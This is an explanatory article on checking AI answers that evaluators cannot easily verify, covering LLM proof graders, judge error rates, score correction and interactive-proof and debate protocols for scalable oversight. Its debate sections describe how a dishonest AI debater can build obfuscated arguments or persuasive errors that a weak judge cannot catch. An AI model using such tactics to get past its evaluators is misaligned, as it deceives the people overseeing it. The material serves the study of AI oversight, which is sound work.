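# Evaluating AI answers that are hard for the evaluator to check

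## What it means to check an answer you could not produce

Anyone who relies on an AI system's answer has to judge whether it is good. This is often easy, as when a multiple-choice question comes with an answer key or a sum takes a second to redo. It is hard when the evaluator could not have produced the answer, as with a long proof or a large program. Research on this problem draws on complexity theory, the statistics of diagnostic tests, and experiments in which people or language models (AI systems that read and write text) grade answers whose quality the experimenters already know.

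One problem from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), a proof-writing contest for high-school students, is to show that for any fixed positive integers *k* and *d*, the base-2*n* digits of *n*<sup>*k*</sup> are all greater than *d* for every large enough odd number *n*. A grader who cannot solve this might receive two proofs that start with a formula for the digits and end with the same line. One is wrong because it applies a lemma without showing that the lemma's conditions hold. The grader can check whether each line follows from the one before, but may not know which lines are crucial to the argument, because people mostly learn that by solving the problem.

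In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran nearly this test. They planted errors (imprecise notation, lemmas without justification) in reference solutions to the six USAMO 2025 problems and graded the resulting 48 proofs by hand from 0 to 7. Then they had 14 language models grade the same proofs. In the "Blind" setting a model received only the problem and the proof, and in the "Full" setting it also received the reference solution and a marking scheme. Their main measure of agreement, quadratic weighted kappa, is 1 when two graders always agree and 0 when they agree no more than by chance, and it penalises large disagreements much more than small ones. The human experts reached 0.76 with each other. No model reached 0.70 even with the full materials, and the best blind result was 0.53. Six problems is a small sample, and a planted flaw in an otherwise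 polished solution may be harder to spot than the flaws models introduce on their own.

A model can grade the same proof very differently depending on whether it has a reference solution and marking scheme. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's model o3 write and then grade a proof for problem B5 of the 2022 Putnam competition, an American undergraduate contest. Given only the problem, o3 called the proof "essentially correct" and awarded it 7 points out of 7. Given a reference solution and a marking scheme as well, it awarded 1 point, because an inequality that the argument needs fails when |*a*<sub>*i*</sub>| > 1. Ma and colleagues then read the 20 proofs on which the two set-ups disagreed most and found that 80% of them combined sophisticated presentation with a basic logical error. On problems where o3 itself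 scored 2 points or fewer as a solver, its grades without the reference solution and marking scheme were 1.4 points too high on average.

### Four grading situations

The grader in the Putnam example was equally skilled both times, and only the material provided with the proof changed. It is useful to sort grading tasks by the material that comes with the answer.

Sometimes the grader has an answer key. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) formalises this case. The judge sees a question *q*, a reference answer *r* and a candidate answer *c*, and decides whether *c* is correct with respect to *r*. Comparing answers takes much less expertise than solving the problem. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of AI answers to questions about statutes, two of the authors, who had no specialised legal training, rated answers using the official answer and the relevant documents. Their ratings agreed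 closely, with a Cohen's kappa (another chance-corrected measure) of 0.88.

An answer key is a less strict guide for proofs, since a valid proof can differ from the reference solution. Ma and colleagues told their human experts to credit such alternatives and not to treat the marking scheme as a rigid checklist. The key still helps a great deal. When o3 had both the reference solution and the marking scheme, its average grading error fell from 1.68 points to 0.96. But a key only helps a judge who can follow it. Ospanov and colleagues found that some smaller models, including GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-8B, graded better without the reference solution. These models often could not follow it and made things up instead.

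Sometimes a program can do the grading, and then nobody needs to know the answer beforehand. Programmers run unit tests, which feed inputs to a piece of code and compare the outputs with the expected ones. Mathematicians can write a proof in the formal language of a proof assistant such as Lean, whose core program then checks every step. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, a benchmark of mathematical problems that people have tried and failed to solve, chosen so that a program can evaluate any proposed solution.

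The hard part is then putting the task into a form that can be tested. Greg Burnham, who leads benchmarking at the research group Epoch AI, says the bottleneck for that benchmark is finding problems that are unsolved, interesting and happen to have verifiable solutions. Ma and colleagues make a similar complaint about proofs, saying that automatic translation from ordinary mathematical prose into a formal language is brittle. A test also covers only what its author put into it, so code can pass every unit test and still fail on an input nobody thought to include.

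Some graders have only the answer and the reasoning behind it, as with the olympiad grader above or a referee reviewing a new theorem. This is usually called *reference-free checking*. Ospanov and colleagues say that their best grading method relies on marking schemes and reference solutions and does not apply without them, and that these do not exist for most real-world work.

An evaluator may still be able to check an answer without a reference solution. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, point to "verification asymmetry", the fact that checking a solution is often easier than finding one. In their example, finding the prime factors of a large number can be very hard, but anyone can multiply proposed factors together and compare the product with the original number. An olympiad proof written in prose has no such quick check, because the reader has to go through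 the steps, and a faulty step may look like all the others.

Finally, there may be no agreed right answer, as with the style of an essay or the tone of a piece of advice. People grade such things differently, so it is sensible to compare a judge's disagreement with people to how much people disagree with one another. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) does this by using human ratings as a reference and expressing a judge's distance from them as an angle, with smaller angles meaning closer agreement. On task quality, a fairly objective rubric, the best AI judge was 55.3° from the reference and a human whose ratings were not part of it was 56.4° away, so the judge was within the human range. On two subjective rubrics, the best AI judges were 67.3° and 70.8° away, well outside the human range.

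Mathematics can move somewhat in this direction too, because people have to agree on what counts as a correct proof. Under the grading rules in *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), a proof passes if it would earn at least 5 of 7 points. It can pass with a small mistake that the reader can easily fix, but it fails if the writer calls a step trivial when the step is not immediately obvious. The experts in Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* used the standard that journals call "accept with minor revisions", and some of the AI answers they graded were borderline.

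### Solvers, judges and two kinds of error

A *solver*, also called a generator, proposer or answerer, is the person or model that produces an answer. A *judge*, also called a verifier, grader or evaluator, is the person or model that decides whether the answer is good. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) represents a solver as a function from problems to solutions, and a judge as a function from problem–solution pairs to 0 (reject) or 1 (accept). One model can be both, as when o3 judged its own Putnam proof.

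A judge who accepts or rejects can go wrong in two ways, and it matters a lot which one. Suppose a solver hands in 100 answers, of which 60 are correct and 40 wrong, and the judge sorts them like this:

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Wrong answers | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| All answers | 64 | 36 | 100 |

The *true acceptance rate* (TPR, for "true positive rate") is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, here 54/60, or 90%. The *false acceptance rate* (FPR, for "false positive rate") is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, here 10/40, or 25%. Some papers instead report the true negative rate, the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects, which equals one minus the FPR. When graders award points on a scale, as in the olympiad studies, someone has to choose a pass mark before either rate can be calculated.

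The judge in the table gives the right verdict on 84 answers out of 100, but that figure doesn't show which kinds of mistakes it makes. *Beyond Case Law* has a real table of this kind, comparing an AI judge's verdicts on GPT-4o's legal answers with human ratings. Per 100 answers, the judge accepted 61.2 correct ones and rejected 10.8 correct ones, while it accepted 0.9 wrong ones and rejected 27.1. It agreed with the human ratings 88.3% of the time, close to the invented judge's 84%. But its TPR is 85% and its FPR is about 3%, so its errors come mostly from being too strict, often with correct answers that leave something unspecified. A user who fears acting on bad legal information would much prefer it to the invented judge, which accepts a quarter of the wrong answers.

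The two rates also help in interpreting results that sound more encouraging than they are. *Hard2Verify* (2025) includes an experiment in which three models checked their own mathematical solutions step by step. The share of steps on which a model's verdict matched that of human annotators was consistently higher than the share it had got right when solving. The paper takes this as a sign that checking is easier than solving, which may well be true. But a judge that accepted every step without reading it would match the annotators on exactly the correct steps, so its score would equal the solver's. A higher score shows only that the judge rejected more wrong steps than correct ones, which is informative but weak evidence that the model can check well.

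### Two meanings of "discrimination"

Researchers use "discrimination" in two senses. *Judge discrimination* is how well a judge separates correct answers from wrong ones. *Benchmark discrimination* is how well a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for comparing models) separates stronger solvers from weaker ones.

How well a benchmark separates strong solvers from weak ones depends on how well its judge separates right answers from wrong ones. A solver's score is the share of its answers that the judge accepts, so a judge who passes wrong answers gives the most undeserved points to the solver with the most wrong answers. If the judge from the table grades one solver who is right 60 times in 100 and another who is right 20 times in 100, they score 64 and 38. The true gap of 40 points is multiplied by TPR minus FPR, also called Youden's J, and shrinks to 26. If the judge accepted everything, both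 solvers would score 100.

Good judging does not guarantee a useful benchmark, however. GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, so a judge with the answer key will almost never make a mistake. On Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* leaderboard of September 2026, the top 17 models all scored between 92.4% and 95.5%. If one treats the questions as independent samples, chance could plausibly explain a gap of up to nearly 5 points between two scores in that range. The leaderboard is therefore little help in identifying the best of the 17, and Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models.

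Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark *saturated* when the top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score that any model seems able to reach. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) uses a simpler rule, that the gap between the best and the median model is under 5% of the score range. The choice of rule matters for GPQA Diamond. Across all 138 models on Vals AI's list, the gap is about 15 points, because the list includes models as old as GPT-3.5. The benchmark still separates old models from new ones, but it no longer ranks the leaders, which is what most people want from it.

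By 2026 this had happened to many of the tests that are easy to grade. Akhtar and colleagues found 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks saturated, and Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* page now lists the short-answer tests GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro, AIME 2025 and MATH-500 under "Legacy Evaluations". In May, Epoch AI said it was obsolete to build benchmarks from text-only tasks that have easily graded answers and that a human expert could finish in several hours. It suggested, among other things, accepting outputs that are hard to grade. Meanwhile, models produce work that few people can check, including proofs of research-level mathematics. For the test that Scientific American covered in June, the organisers paid experts to meet at Harvard for two days to review AI-written proofs. Peer review of a typical mathematical proof takes half a year or more.

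## What complexity theory says about checking without solving

A referee who spends half a year on a proof may end up redoing much of the author's work. Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much time and memory problems require, has several results on how a judge can check an answer without redoing the work. In these results, the solver (usually called the *prover*) may lie and can be far more powerful than the judge (the *verifier*). The judge works in *polynomial time*, meaning its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, such as its square or cube. Theorists use this as a rough definition of "feasible".

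### Certificates

In the simplest case, the solver can supply something that makes the claim easy to check. Filling in a Sudoku grid can take a lot of trial and error. Checking a completed grid takes 27 quick tests, one for each row, column and box, to confirm that each contains the digits 1 to 9, plus a check that the printed clues are unchanged. The completed grid is a *certificate*, or *witness*, for the claim that the puzzle has a solution. Similarly, two factors of a large number, both greater than 1, are a witness for the claim that the number is not prime.

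In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) describe the difference between solving and checking in terms of a judge *H* who runs in polynomial time. The questions the judge can answer alone form the class P. If a solver may supply a witness *x*, and the answer to a question *q* is "yes" exactly when some *x* makes *H*(*q*, *x*) true, the questions form the class NP, which contains P. Most theorists believe that NP is larger than P, which would mean that for some problems a judge can check a witness quickly but nobody can find one quickly.

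A witness usually helps to check only one of the two possible answers to a yes-or-no question. A completed grid proves that a Sudoku has a solution, but a solver who says that a large puzzle has none may have nothing to show except a very long record of failed attempts. Similarly, one input that crashes a program proves that the program has a bug, but a claim that it has no bugs rarely comes with such short evidence.

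### Random tests and interactive proofs

A judge can sometimes check an answer without a witness by using a random test. Suppose a solver multiplies two square matrices *A* and *B*, each with *d* rows and columns, and reports the product *C*. Multiplying them again by the schoolbook method takes about *d*<sup>3</sup> multiplications. In a test that Freivalds published in 1977, the judge instead picks a vector *t* whose entries are random zeros and ones, computes *Bt*, then *A*(*Bt*), and compares the result with *Ct*. The three matrix-vector products take about 3*d*<sup>2</sup> multiplications. When *d* is 1,000, that is 3 million instead of a billion.

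If *C* is right, the two results always agree. If *C* is wrong, they disagree at least half the time. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) gives a short proof. Let *D* = *AB* − *C*, and suppose that its entry in row *j* and column *k* is not zero. If every other entry of *t* is fixed, changing the *k*-th from 0 to 1 changes the *j*-th entry of *Dt* by *D*<sub>*jk*</sub>, so that entry of *Dt* can be zero for at most one of the two choices. The check therefore misses the error with probability at most 1/2.

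The chance of missing an error in one round can be exactly 1/2, as a small example shows. Let *A* have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let *B* have rows (2, 0) and (1, 2). The true product has rows (4, 4) and (10, 8), but the solver reports a matrix *C* with rows (4, 4) and (10, 9). Of the four possible vectors *t*, only (0, 1) and (1, 1) reveal the error; (0, 0) and (1, 0) miss it. Each repetition with a fresh random vector at least halves the chance of missing an error, so after ten rounds that chance is at most 1/1,024. The judge's false acceptance rate is then below 0.1%, while its true acceptance rate remains 100%. The solver must commit to *C* before seeing the vectors, or it could choose an error that they all miss.

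A judge can also ask the solver questions. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) describes an *interactive proof* as an exchange in which a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weak verifier of a statement. An honest prover should be able to get a true statement accepted (*completeness*), and no prover should be able to get a false one accepted except with small probability (*soundness*). Completeness therefore sets a minimum true acceptance rate, and soundness sets a maximum false acceptance rate, whatever strategy the prover uses.

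The standard example concerns graphs, which are sets of points with lines joining some of them. Two graphs are *isomorphic* if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. The relabelling is a witness that they are isomorphic, but there is no obvious witness that they are not. With 20 points there are about 2.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> relabellings to rule out. An interactive proof gets around this as follows:

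1. The judge secretly flips a coin to choose one of the two graphs.
2. The judge shuffles the labels of that graph at random and shows the result to the prover.
3. The prover says which graph it came from, and the judge compares this with the coin.

If the graphs differ, a powerful enough prover can always tell which one the judge shuffled. If they are isomorphic, a shuffled copy of one looks the same as a shuffled copy of the other, so even a prover with unlimited computing power can only guess and is wrong half the time. A guessing prover would give ten correct answers in a row only once in 1,024 attempts, so the judge gets good evidence that the graphs differ without learning how they differ. This only works if the coin stays hidden, because a prover who saw it could answer correctly whether or not the claim was true.

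Shamir proved in 1992 that interactive proofs exist for every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if the computation takes exponentially long (recounted in Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023, *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*). But the theorem requires a mathematically precise task. It fails in general if the computation must consult a "black box", something that gives answers but whose inner workings nobody can write down. Human judgement of whether a contract clause is fair is a black box, and many of the tasks people want AI to do depend on such judgements.

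### Debate

The result can still hold with the black box if two provers argue against each other. Irving and colleagues propose that two AI systems debate a question in front of a human, who decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Their central theorem is that debate can settle any question in PSPACE if the judge is a polynomial-time algorithm and both debaters play perfectly.

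One of their examples is counting the primes in a range. Alice states the total and the count for the lower half, which also fixes her count for the upper half. If her total is wrong, at least one of the halves must be wrong too, and Bob says which. They then divide that half in the same way until a single number is left. Suppose Alice says that there are 7 primes from 0 to 15, when there are actually 6:

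| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | How Alice divides it | Half that Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 7 | 6 | 4 in 0–7, 3 in 8–15 | 8–15 |
| 8–15 | 3 | 2 | 2 in 8–11, 1 in 12–15 | 8–11 |
| 8–11 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 8–9, 1 in 10–11 | 8–9 |
| 8–9 | 1 | 0 | 0 at 8, 1 at 9 | 9 |

The judge doesn't know the true counts and only has to check that Alice's numbers add up and, at the end, that 9 = 3 × 3. If Alice had told the truth from the start, Bob would have lost whichever half he disputed.

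The same halving works for any long deterministic computation. Alice states what is in the computer's memory at the midpoint, and Bob says which half contains a mistake. After 100 rounds they have narrowed 2<sup>100</sup> steps down to one, which the judge can check. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) analyzes how much of a debate the judge has to read. In its simplest protocol, Alice writes down the output of every gate in a circuit (a network of elementary logical operations) and Bob points to one he says is wrong. The judge reads Bob's pointer, the output of that gate and its two inputs, which come to about 23 bits for a circuit with a million gates.

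This saves work for the judge but not for the debaters. Bob has to know which half is wrong, and the best method that Irving and colleagues cite for counting primes takes exponential time. They also say that debate depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, and that whether this holds with human judges is an empirical question.

### Is checking easier than solving?

NP is defined as the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. The belief that P and NP differ is therefore only the belief that some of these problems are hard to solve. This is one reason not to conclude from these results that checking is generally easier than solving.

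Checking an arbitrary answer can also be harder than producing a good one. It is easy to write a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops running, since a single line that prints a word will do. But no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it halts.

This example holds the method of checking fixed. If the judge can instead choose the *proof system* (the rules for what counts as a proof and how to check it), then checking the answer to a yes-or-no question is no harder than solving it, because the judge could ask for an empty proof and run the solver's own method. But a judge who can't run that method needs a proof system in which checking is much easier than solving, and not every problem has one.

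A more practical reply is that the judge can reject unclear answers. Someone who asks for a program that halts can send back any program that doesn't *obviously* halt and ask for a simpler one. This lowers the true acceptance rate but keeps the false acceptance rate down. That seems fine when the solver is merely careless, but it is less reassuring when the solver is trying to fool the judge, because a program can look as if it obviously halts and still contain a trick.

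Defenders of the inference reply that someone else can then point out the trick. Finding a security hole in a large program is hard, but confirming a specific report of one is usually easy. Sceptics respond that people would mostly be unaware of any flaws that stayed hard to recognise even after someone pointed them out, so the lack of known examples is weak evidence. The disagreement depends on how often a judge fails to recognise a real flaw when shown it. Experiments with critics can measure that rate, but complexity theory can't determine it.

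Another problem is that a certificate is useful only for a claim the judge knew to ask about, and a non-expert may not know which questions to ask. A customer can see that a program runs but may not think to ask whether other programmers can read the code or change it later. Even checking correctness alone requires someone to state exactly what the program should do, which can be about as much work as writing the program.

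### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

In the prime-counting debate, Bob could always say which half was wrong. But when Barnes and Christiano ran debates with human debaters and judges, many of them about physics problems, they found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate (*Debate update*). They call this an *obfuscated argument*: both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, but neither knows which step contains the error.

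Their simplest example is a debate over whether RSA-2048, a very large number that is hard to factor, has any prime factors. The honest debater runs a fast test showing that the number is not prime, and proves that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater picks some number *X* and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below *X* and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but an honest debater who could reliably tell which one could also factor the number. As of July 2026, researchers knew of no polynomial-time algorithm for factoring.

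The judge can't identify the liar from an opponent's failure to point to a specific mistake, because the dishonest debater can also say that the honest proof must contain an error somewhere in its many steps. Checking a few steps doesn't help much either, because every step of the honest argument is correct and so is nearly every step of the dishonest one. If one step in 10,000 is wrong, a judge who checks 100 at random will find it 1% of the time.

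Barnes and Christiano don't think the RSA example itself would defeat a debate, because a judge could learn to distrust arguments of that form. They worry more about a general method. The dishonest debater picks a sub-claim that sounds reasonable, would support the desired answer, and has about an even chance of being true if that answer is wrong. Repeating this many times produces a long argument with a hidden flaw, and in the physics debates such arguments looked much like honest ones.

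The theorem about PSPACE avoids the problem by giving the debaters unlimited computing power, so they could factor the number. If the debaters are limited to polynomial time, Barnes and Christiano say, the judge can trust only conclusions in a class called MA, which is roughly NP with a judge who may also use random tests.

*Doubly-efficient debate*, the protocol in the 2023 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, deals with this by making one debater write out the whole argument in steps that a patient human could check. The other debater points to a step it claims is wrong, and the judge examines only that step. Because every step is written down, an honest opponent can find a mistake by going through them all. The paper proves that the honest side can win in polynomial time, even against a liar with unlimited computing power, and that the number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length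 of the argument. In its example of an AI-written contract, a human would read a fixed number of sentences however long the contract was.

This guarantee is strong, but it depends on demanding assumptions. The debaters must predict human judgements accurately. If human answers vary at random, small changes in the probability of each answer must not affect the conclusion too much. The full written argument must also exist, so the protocol can't use an expert's correct judgement when the reasons for it would take impossibly long to spell out for a layperson.

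In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) try to do without the full written argument. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into *q* sub-claims. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that each sub-claim is true, but doesn't have to find the false one. Alice then picks one of the probabilities and says whether it is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that sub-claim, and a human judgement settles the last round. If Alice is right about the direction of Bob's error, she gets a reward proportional to its size.

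Suppose Alice has hidden one false sub-claim among the *q* and doesn't know which one it is. Bob can give each a 1/*q* chance of being false. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, so Bob is off by only 1/*q* and her reward is very small. The paper proves that an honest Bob can keep a dishonest Alice's average reward small with computing power not much greater than hers, as long as *q* stays small.

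An honest Alice is sure to win only if she can answer all of her own sub-claims and her argument is *stable*. An argument is ρ-stable if changing each sub-answer with probability at most ε changes the conclusion with probability at most ρε. In the paper's example, two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. A quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority verdict, so ρ is 4. Bob can beat a correct but unstable argument by assigning low probabilities to many of its sub-claims, so the protocol errs towards rejecting good answers. The current version of the theorem dates from July 2026, when three new co-authors corrected a mistake in the original preprint's definition of stability.

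Stability is a bad fit for mathematical proofs. If all *q* sub-claims must hold, making a randomly chosen one false changes each with probability only 1/*q* but always makes the conclusion fail, so ρ equals *q*. The protocol saves a lot of work over checking the full argument only when ρ is much smaller than *q*. The protocol looks more promising for conclusions that rest on many independent pieces of evidence.

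Chen and colleagues reach a similar condition without debate. They doubt that two AI systems will always be equally capable and that one of them will be truthful, so they return to a single prover. No such proof can be efficient for every task that relies on human judgements, because when the result depends on every judgement, the judge has to check them all. They therefore assume that the result stays the same when a small share of the judgements are wrong. A lying prover then has to falsify more than that share to change the result, and random checks can catch this. If the share is 5%, for example, 60 random checks would miss the fraud less than 5% of the time. The full protocol is more complicated, because the prover might also lie about which questions came up in the computation.

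### Judges who make mistakes

In most of these results the judge carries out every check correctly, which people don't always do. Zhang and colleagues drop this assumption. They model a person questioning a language model as an interactive proof in which the person may carry out a check wrongly, and they use two bounds for each round:

- *q* is the highest probability that a false claim passes the check when the person does it correctly. For Freivalds' test, *q* is 1/2.
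- *c* is the lowest probability that the person does the check correctly, whatever the model has just said.

In the worst case, a botched check always passes a false claim, so a false claim survives a round with probability at most 1 − *c*(1 − *q*). The person keeps a running score that starts at 1 and divides it by this bound after every passed check. They reject the claim if any check fails and accept it once the score reaches 1/δ, where δ is the largest tolerable chance of accepting a false claim. If the claim is false, the expected score never rises above 1. By a standard inequality, the probability that the score ever reaches 1/δ is then at most δ, however the model adapts its answers.

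The guarantee for true claims is weaker. Each round needed contributes a factor of *c* times the chance that the model answers adequately, and the person accepts a true claim with probability at least the product of these factors. Suppose someone does Freivalds' test correctly 95% of the time and wants δ to be 5%. Each pass multiplies the score by about 1.9, so five passes are enough. But even if the model always answers well, the guaranteed chance of accepting a correct product is only 0.95<sup>5</sup>, or 77%. More checks lower the bound on false acceptances, but they also give the person more chances to wrongly reject a true claim.

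The benefit of splitting a review into small checks depends on how much easier they are than one big check. For matrices with 20 rows, Zhang and colleagues compare checking a product with five rounds of Freivalds' test and checking it with a single direct multiplication. Under their assumptions about human effort, the five rounds accept a wrong product at most 3.3% of the time, and direct multiplication does so at most 6.2% of the time. When they halve the assumed mental load of direct multiplication, its bound falls to 3.4% and it does better than the five rounds at accepting correct products.

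The approach works poorly when each check covers only a small part of the claim. In another of their examples, an organiser reviews a conference schedule by testing one of its 100 requirements at random in each round. If the schedule has a single conflict and the organiser does 90% of checks correctly, the schedule must pass 332 checks to bring δ down to 5%. By then the guaranteed chance of accepting a correct schedule is practically zero, so the organiser would do better to check all 100 requirements once. Zhang and colleagues assumed the values of *c* in these examples and did not test the protocol with human reviewers.

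## Why lax checking makes weak and strong solvers look alike

A short formula shows how much a judge's two error rates shrink the gap between a strong solver and a weak one. The examples below use one solver that is right on 80% of a test's questions and another that is right on 50%.

### From skill to score

Let *p* be the share of questions that a solver gets right. The judge accepts a fraction TPR of those answers, which adds *p* × TPR to the solver's score. The judge also accepts a fraction FPR of the wrong answers, which adds (1 − *p*) × FPR. The expected score *q* is therefore

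*q* = *p* × TPR + (1 − *p*) × FPR = FPR + *p* × (TPR − FPR).

A solver that gets everything wrong scores the judge's false positive rate (FPR), and one that gets everything right scores its true positive rate (TPR). All other solvers score between these two rates, in a range whose width is TPR − FPR, known as Youden's J. If the judge has the same two rates for both solvers being compared, the measured gap between them is therefore the true gap multiplied by J.

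Here are the scores the two solvers would get from a strict judge and a lax one. Both judges accept 95% of correct answers.

| | Strict judge (FPR 5%) | Lax judge (FPR 70%) |
|---|---|---|
| Youden's J | 0.90 | 0.25 |
| Score of the strong solver (right 80% of the time) | 77% | 90% |
| Score of the weak solver (right 50% of the time) | 50% | 82.5% |
| Measured gap | 27 points | 7.5 points |
| Graded answers needed per solver | about 46 | about 327 |

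A smaller gap takes more answers to detect. The last row gives the number of answers per solver an evaluator needs for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, using a statistical test that reports a difference 5% of the time when none exists. For two scores *q*<sub>1</sub> and *q*<sub>2</sub>, that number is about 7.85 × [*q*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *q*<sub>1</sub>) + *q*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *q*<sub>2</sub>)] / (*q*<sub>1</sub> − *q*<sub>2</sub>)<sup>2</sup>. With a perfect judge, the evaluator would need about 36 answers per solver. The strict judge raises that number a little, and the lax judge raises it a lot. With 198 questions, the size of GPQA Diamond, an evaluator using the lax judge would detect the difference a little under 60% of the time. These figures treat the two solvers' results as independent. An evaluator who gives both solvers the same questions and compares their results question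 by question usually needs fewer answers.

A harsh judge can also have a low J. One who accepts 30% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones has the same J of 0.25. This judge accepts 25% of one solver's answers and 17.5% of the other's, again a gap of 7.5 points, and needs about 463 answers per solver to tell them apart.

### When the judge is easier on one solver

So far the lax judge has accepted 70% of each solver's errors. Now suppose the weak solver's errors are more persuasive, so the judge accepts 90% of them but still 70% of the strong solver's. The weak solver then scores 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.90 = 92.5%, which beats the strong solver's 90%. Grading more answers would only make this wrong ranking look more certain.

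A modest bias can lead a lax judge to rank the weak solver above the strong one. In this example, the lax judge accepts 70% of the strong solver's errors, and the weak solver takes the lead once the judge accepts more than 85% of the weak solver's errors. The strict judge accepts 5% of the strong solver's errors and would have to accept more than 59% of the weak solver's to reverse the ranking.

The bias can also favour the strong solver. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) measured the FPR of the unit tests in HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, using the more thorough HumanEval+ tests to identify wrong programs that had passed the original ones. Across 17 models, the original tests' FPR rose with the model's skill, from 1.5% for the small model Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. With those two rates, the solvers in the example would score about 48% and 82%, a gap of 34 points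 instead of the true 30. So lax checking makes solvers look alike only when the judge is about equally lax with all of them.

If the judge gives numerical scores, the evaluator may be able to fix this by setting a separate pass mark for each solver. Iyengar tested this on 19 reward models (models trained to score answers), using mathematical answers from a larger and a smaller version of Llama 3.1. With a common pass mark, 16 of the 19 accepted the larger model's wrong answers more often than the smaller model's. When each solver had its own pass mark, set so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only 9 did. However, unit tests have no pass mark to adjust, and setting a pass mark for each solver requires correctly graded answers from that solver.

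### Correcting the scores

An evaluator who knows the judge's error rates can solve the score formula for *p*:

*p* = (*q* − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to AI judges, whose raw scores are generally biased estimates of a solver's accuracy. The evaluator first estimates the two rates from a *calibration set* of answers graded by both people and the AI judge. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) analyses how the corrected estimate varies from sample to sample, assuming J is not zero. When J is zero, the judge accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate, so its verdicts give no information about the solver's accuracy.

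The correction works when the lax judge has the same error rates for both solvers. It gives (0.90 − 0.70) / 0.25 = 0.80 for the strong solver and (0.825 − 0.70) / 0.25 = 0.50 for the weak one. But dividing by 0.25 multiplies the random error by four. With 400 graded answers, the 95% margin for the strong solver is about ±3 points on the raw score and ±12 points on the corrected score, even if the evaluator knows the judge's rates exactly. Correcting the scores doesn't make the two solvers easier to tell apart, because it multiplies the gap between them and the random error by the same factor.

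Errors in the estimated rates also change the corrected scores. If the evaluator estimated the lax judge's false positive rate at 65% instead of 70%, the weak solver's corrected score would be 58%.

The correction fails badly in the example with persuasive errors. If the evaluator uses the strong solver's FPR for both solvers, the weak solver's corrected score is (0.925 − 0.70) / 0.25 = 0.90, although it is right only half the time. Its false lead over the strong solver grows from 2.5 points to 10. Using the weak solver's own FPR of 90% gives the right answer on average, but J is then only 0.05, so the correction multiplies the random error by 20. With 400 answers, the margin of error is about 52 points either way.

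*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a similar result with real judges. Two fairly small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark that covers many academic subjects. Two other models, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, acted as judges. They saw the question and the solver's reasoning, but not the letter of its final answer, and had to say whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. Since the questions have an answer key, Fiedler could calculate J for each judge on each solver's answers. J ranged from 0.09 to 0.67 across the judges, solvers and four subjects.

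In biology, Gemma 3 answered 76.6% of the questions correctly and Qwen 71.8%. Mistral Large accepted 69.9% of Gemma 3's answers and 82.6% of Qwen's, so it ranked them in the wrong order. Fiedler then applied the Rogan–Gladen correction to both solvers, using error rates measured only on Qwen's answers. Reusing rates this way is tempting because it avoids grading a calibration set for every new model. The corrected scores put Gemma 3 behind by 33 points (95% interval 19 to 49), when it was actually ahead by 4.8. Measuring the rates separately for each solver removed the false certainty, but the interval then ranged from a 64-point deficit for Gemma 3 to a 53-point lead.

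This reversal happened mainly because Mistral Large rejected more of Gemma 3's right answers. It accepted 99% of Qwen's right answers but only 75% of Gemma 3's, so Gemma 3 lost more than 18 points. Persuasive errors had a smaller effect, and would have slightly favoured Gemma 3, since Mistral Large accepted 65% of its wrong answers and about 60% of Qwen's. Some of the rejections of right answers may have been reasonable. The judges were told to assess whether the reasoning was accurate and sufficient, but the answer key only shows whether the final letter was right, so rejecting a lucky guess that followed bad reasoning counts here as a mistake.

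A comparison can also come out right by luck. On law questions, Mistral Large scored Gemma 3 at 72% and Qwen at 70%, but they were right on only 33% and 31%. Its J was 0.14 for one and 0.18 for the other. If J had been about that size and equal for both, the true gap of 2.6 points would have shrunk to less than half a point. The measured gap was 2.5 points because the errors in the two scores happened to cancel, so the gap alone would have made the judge look excellent.

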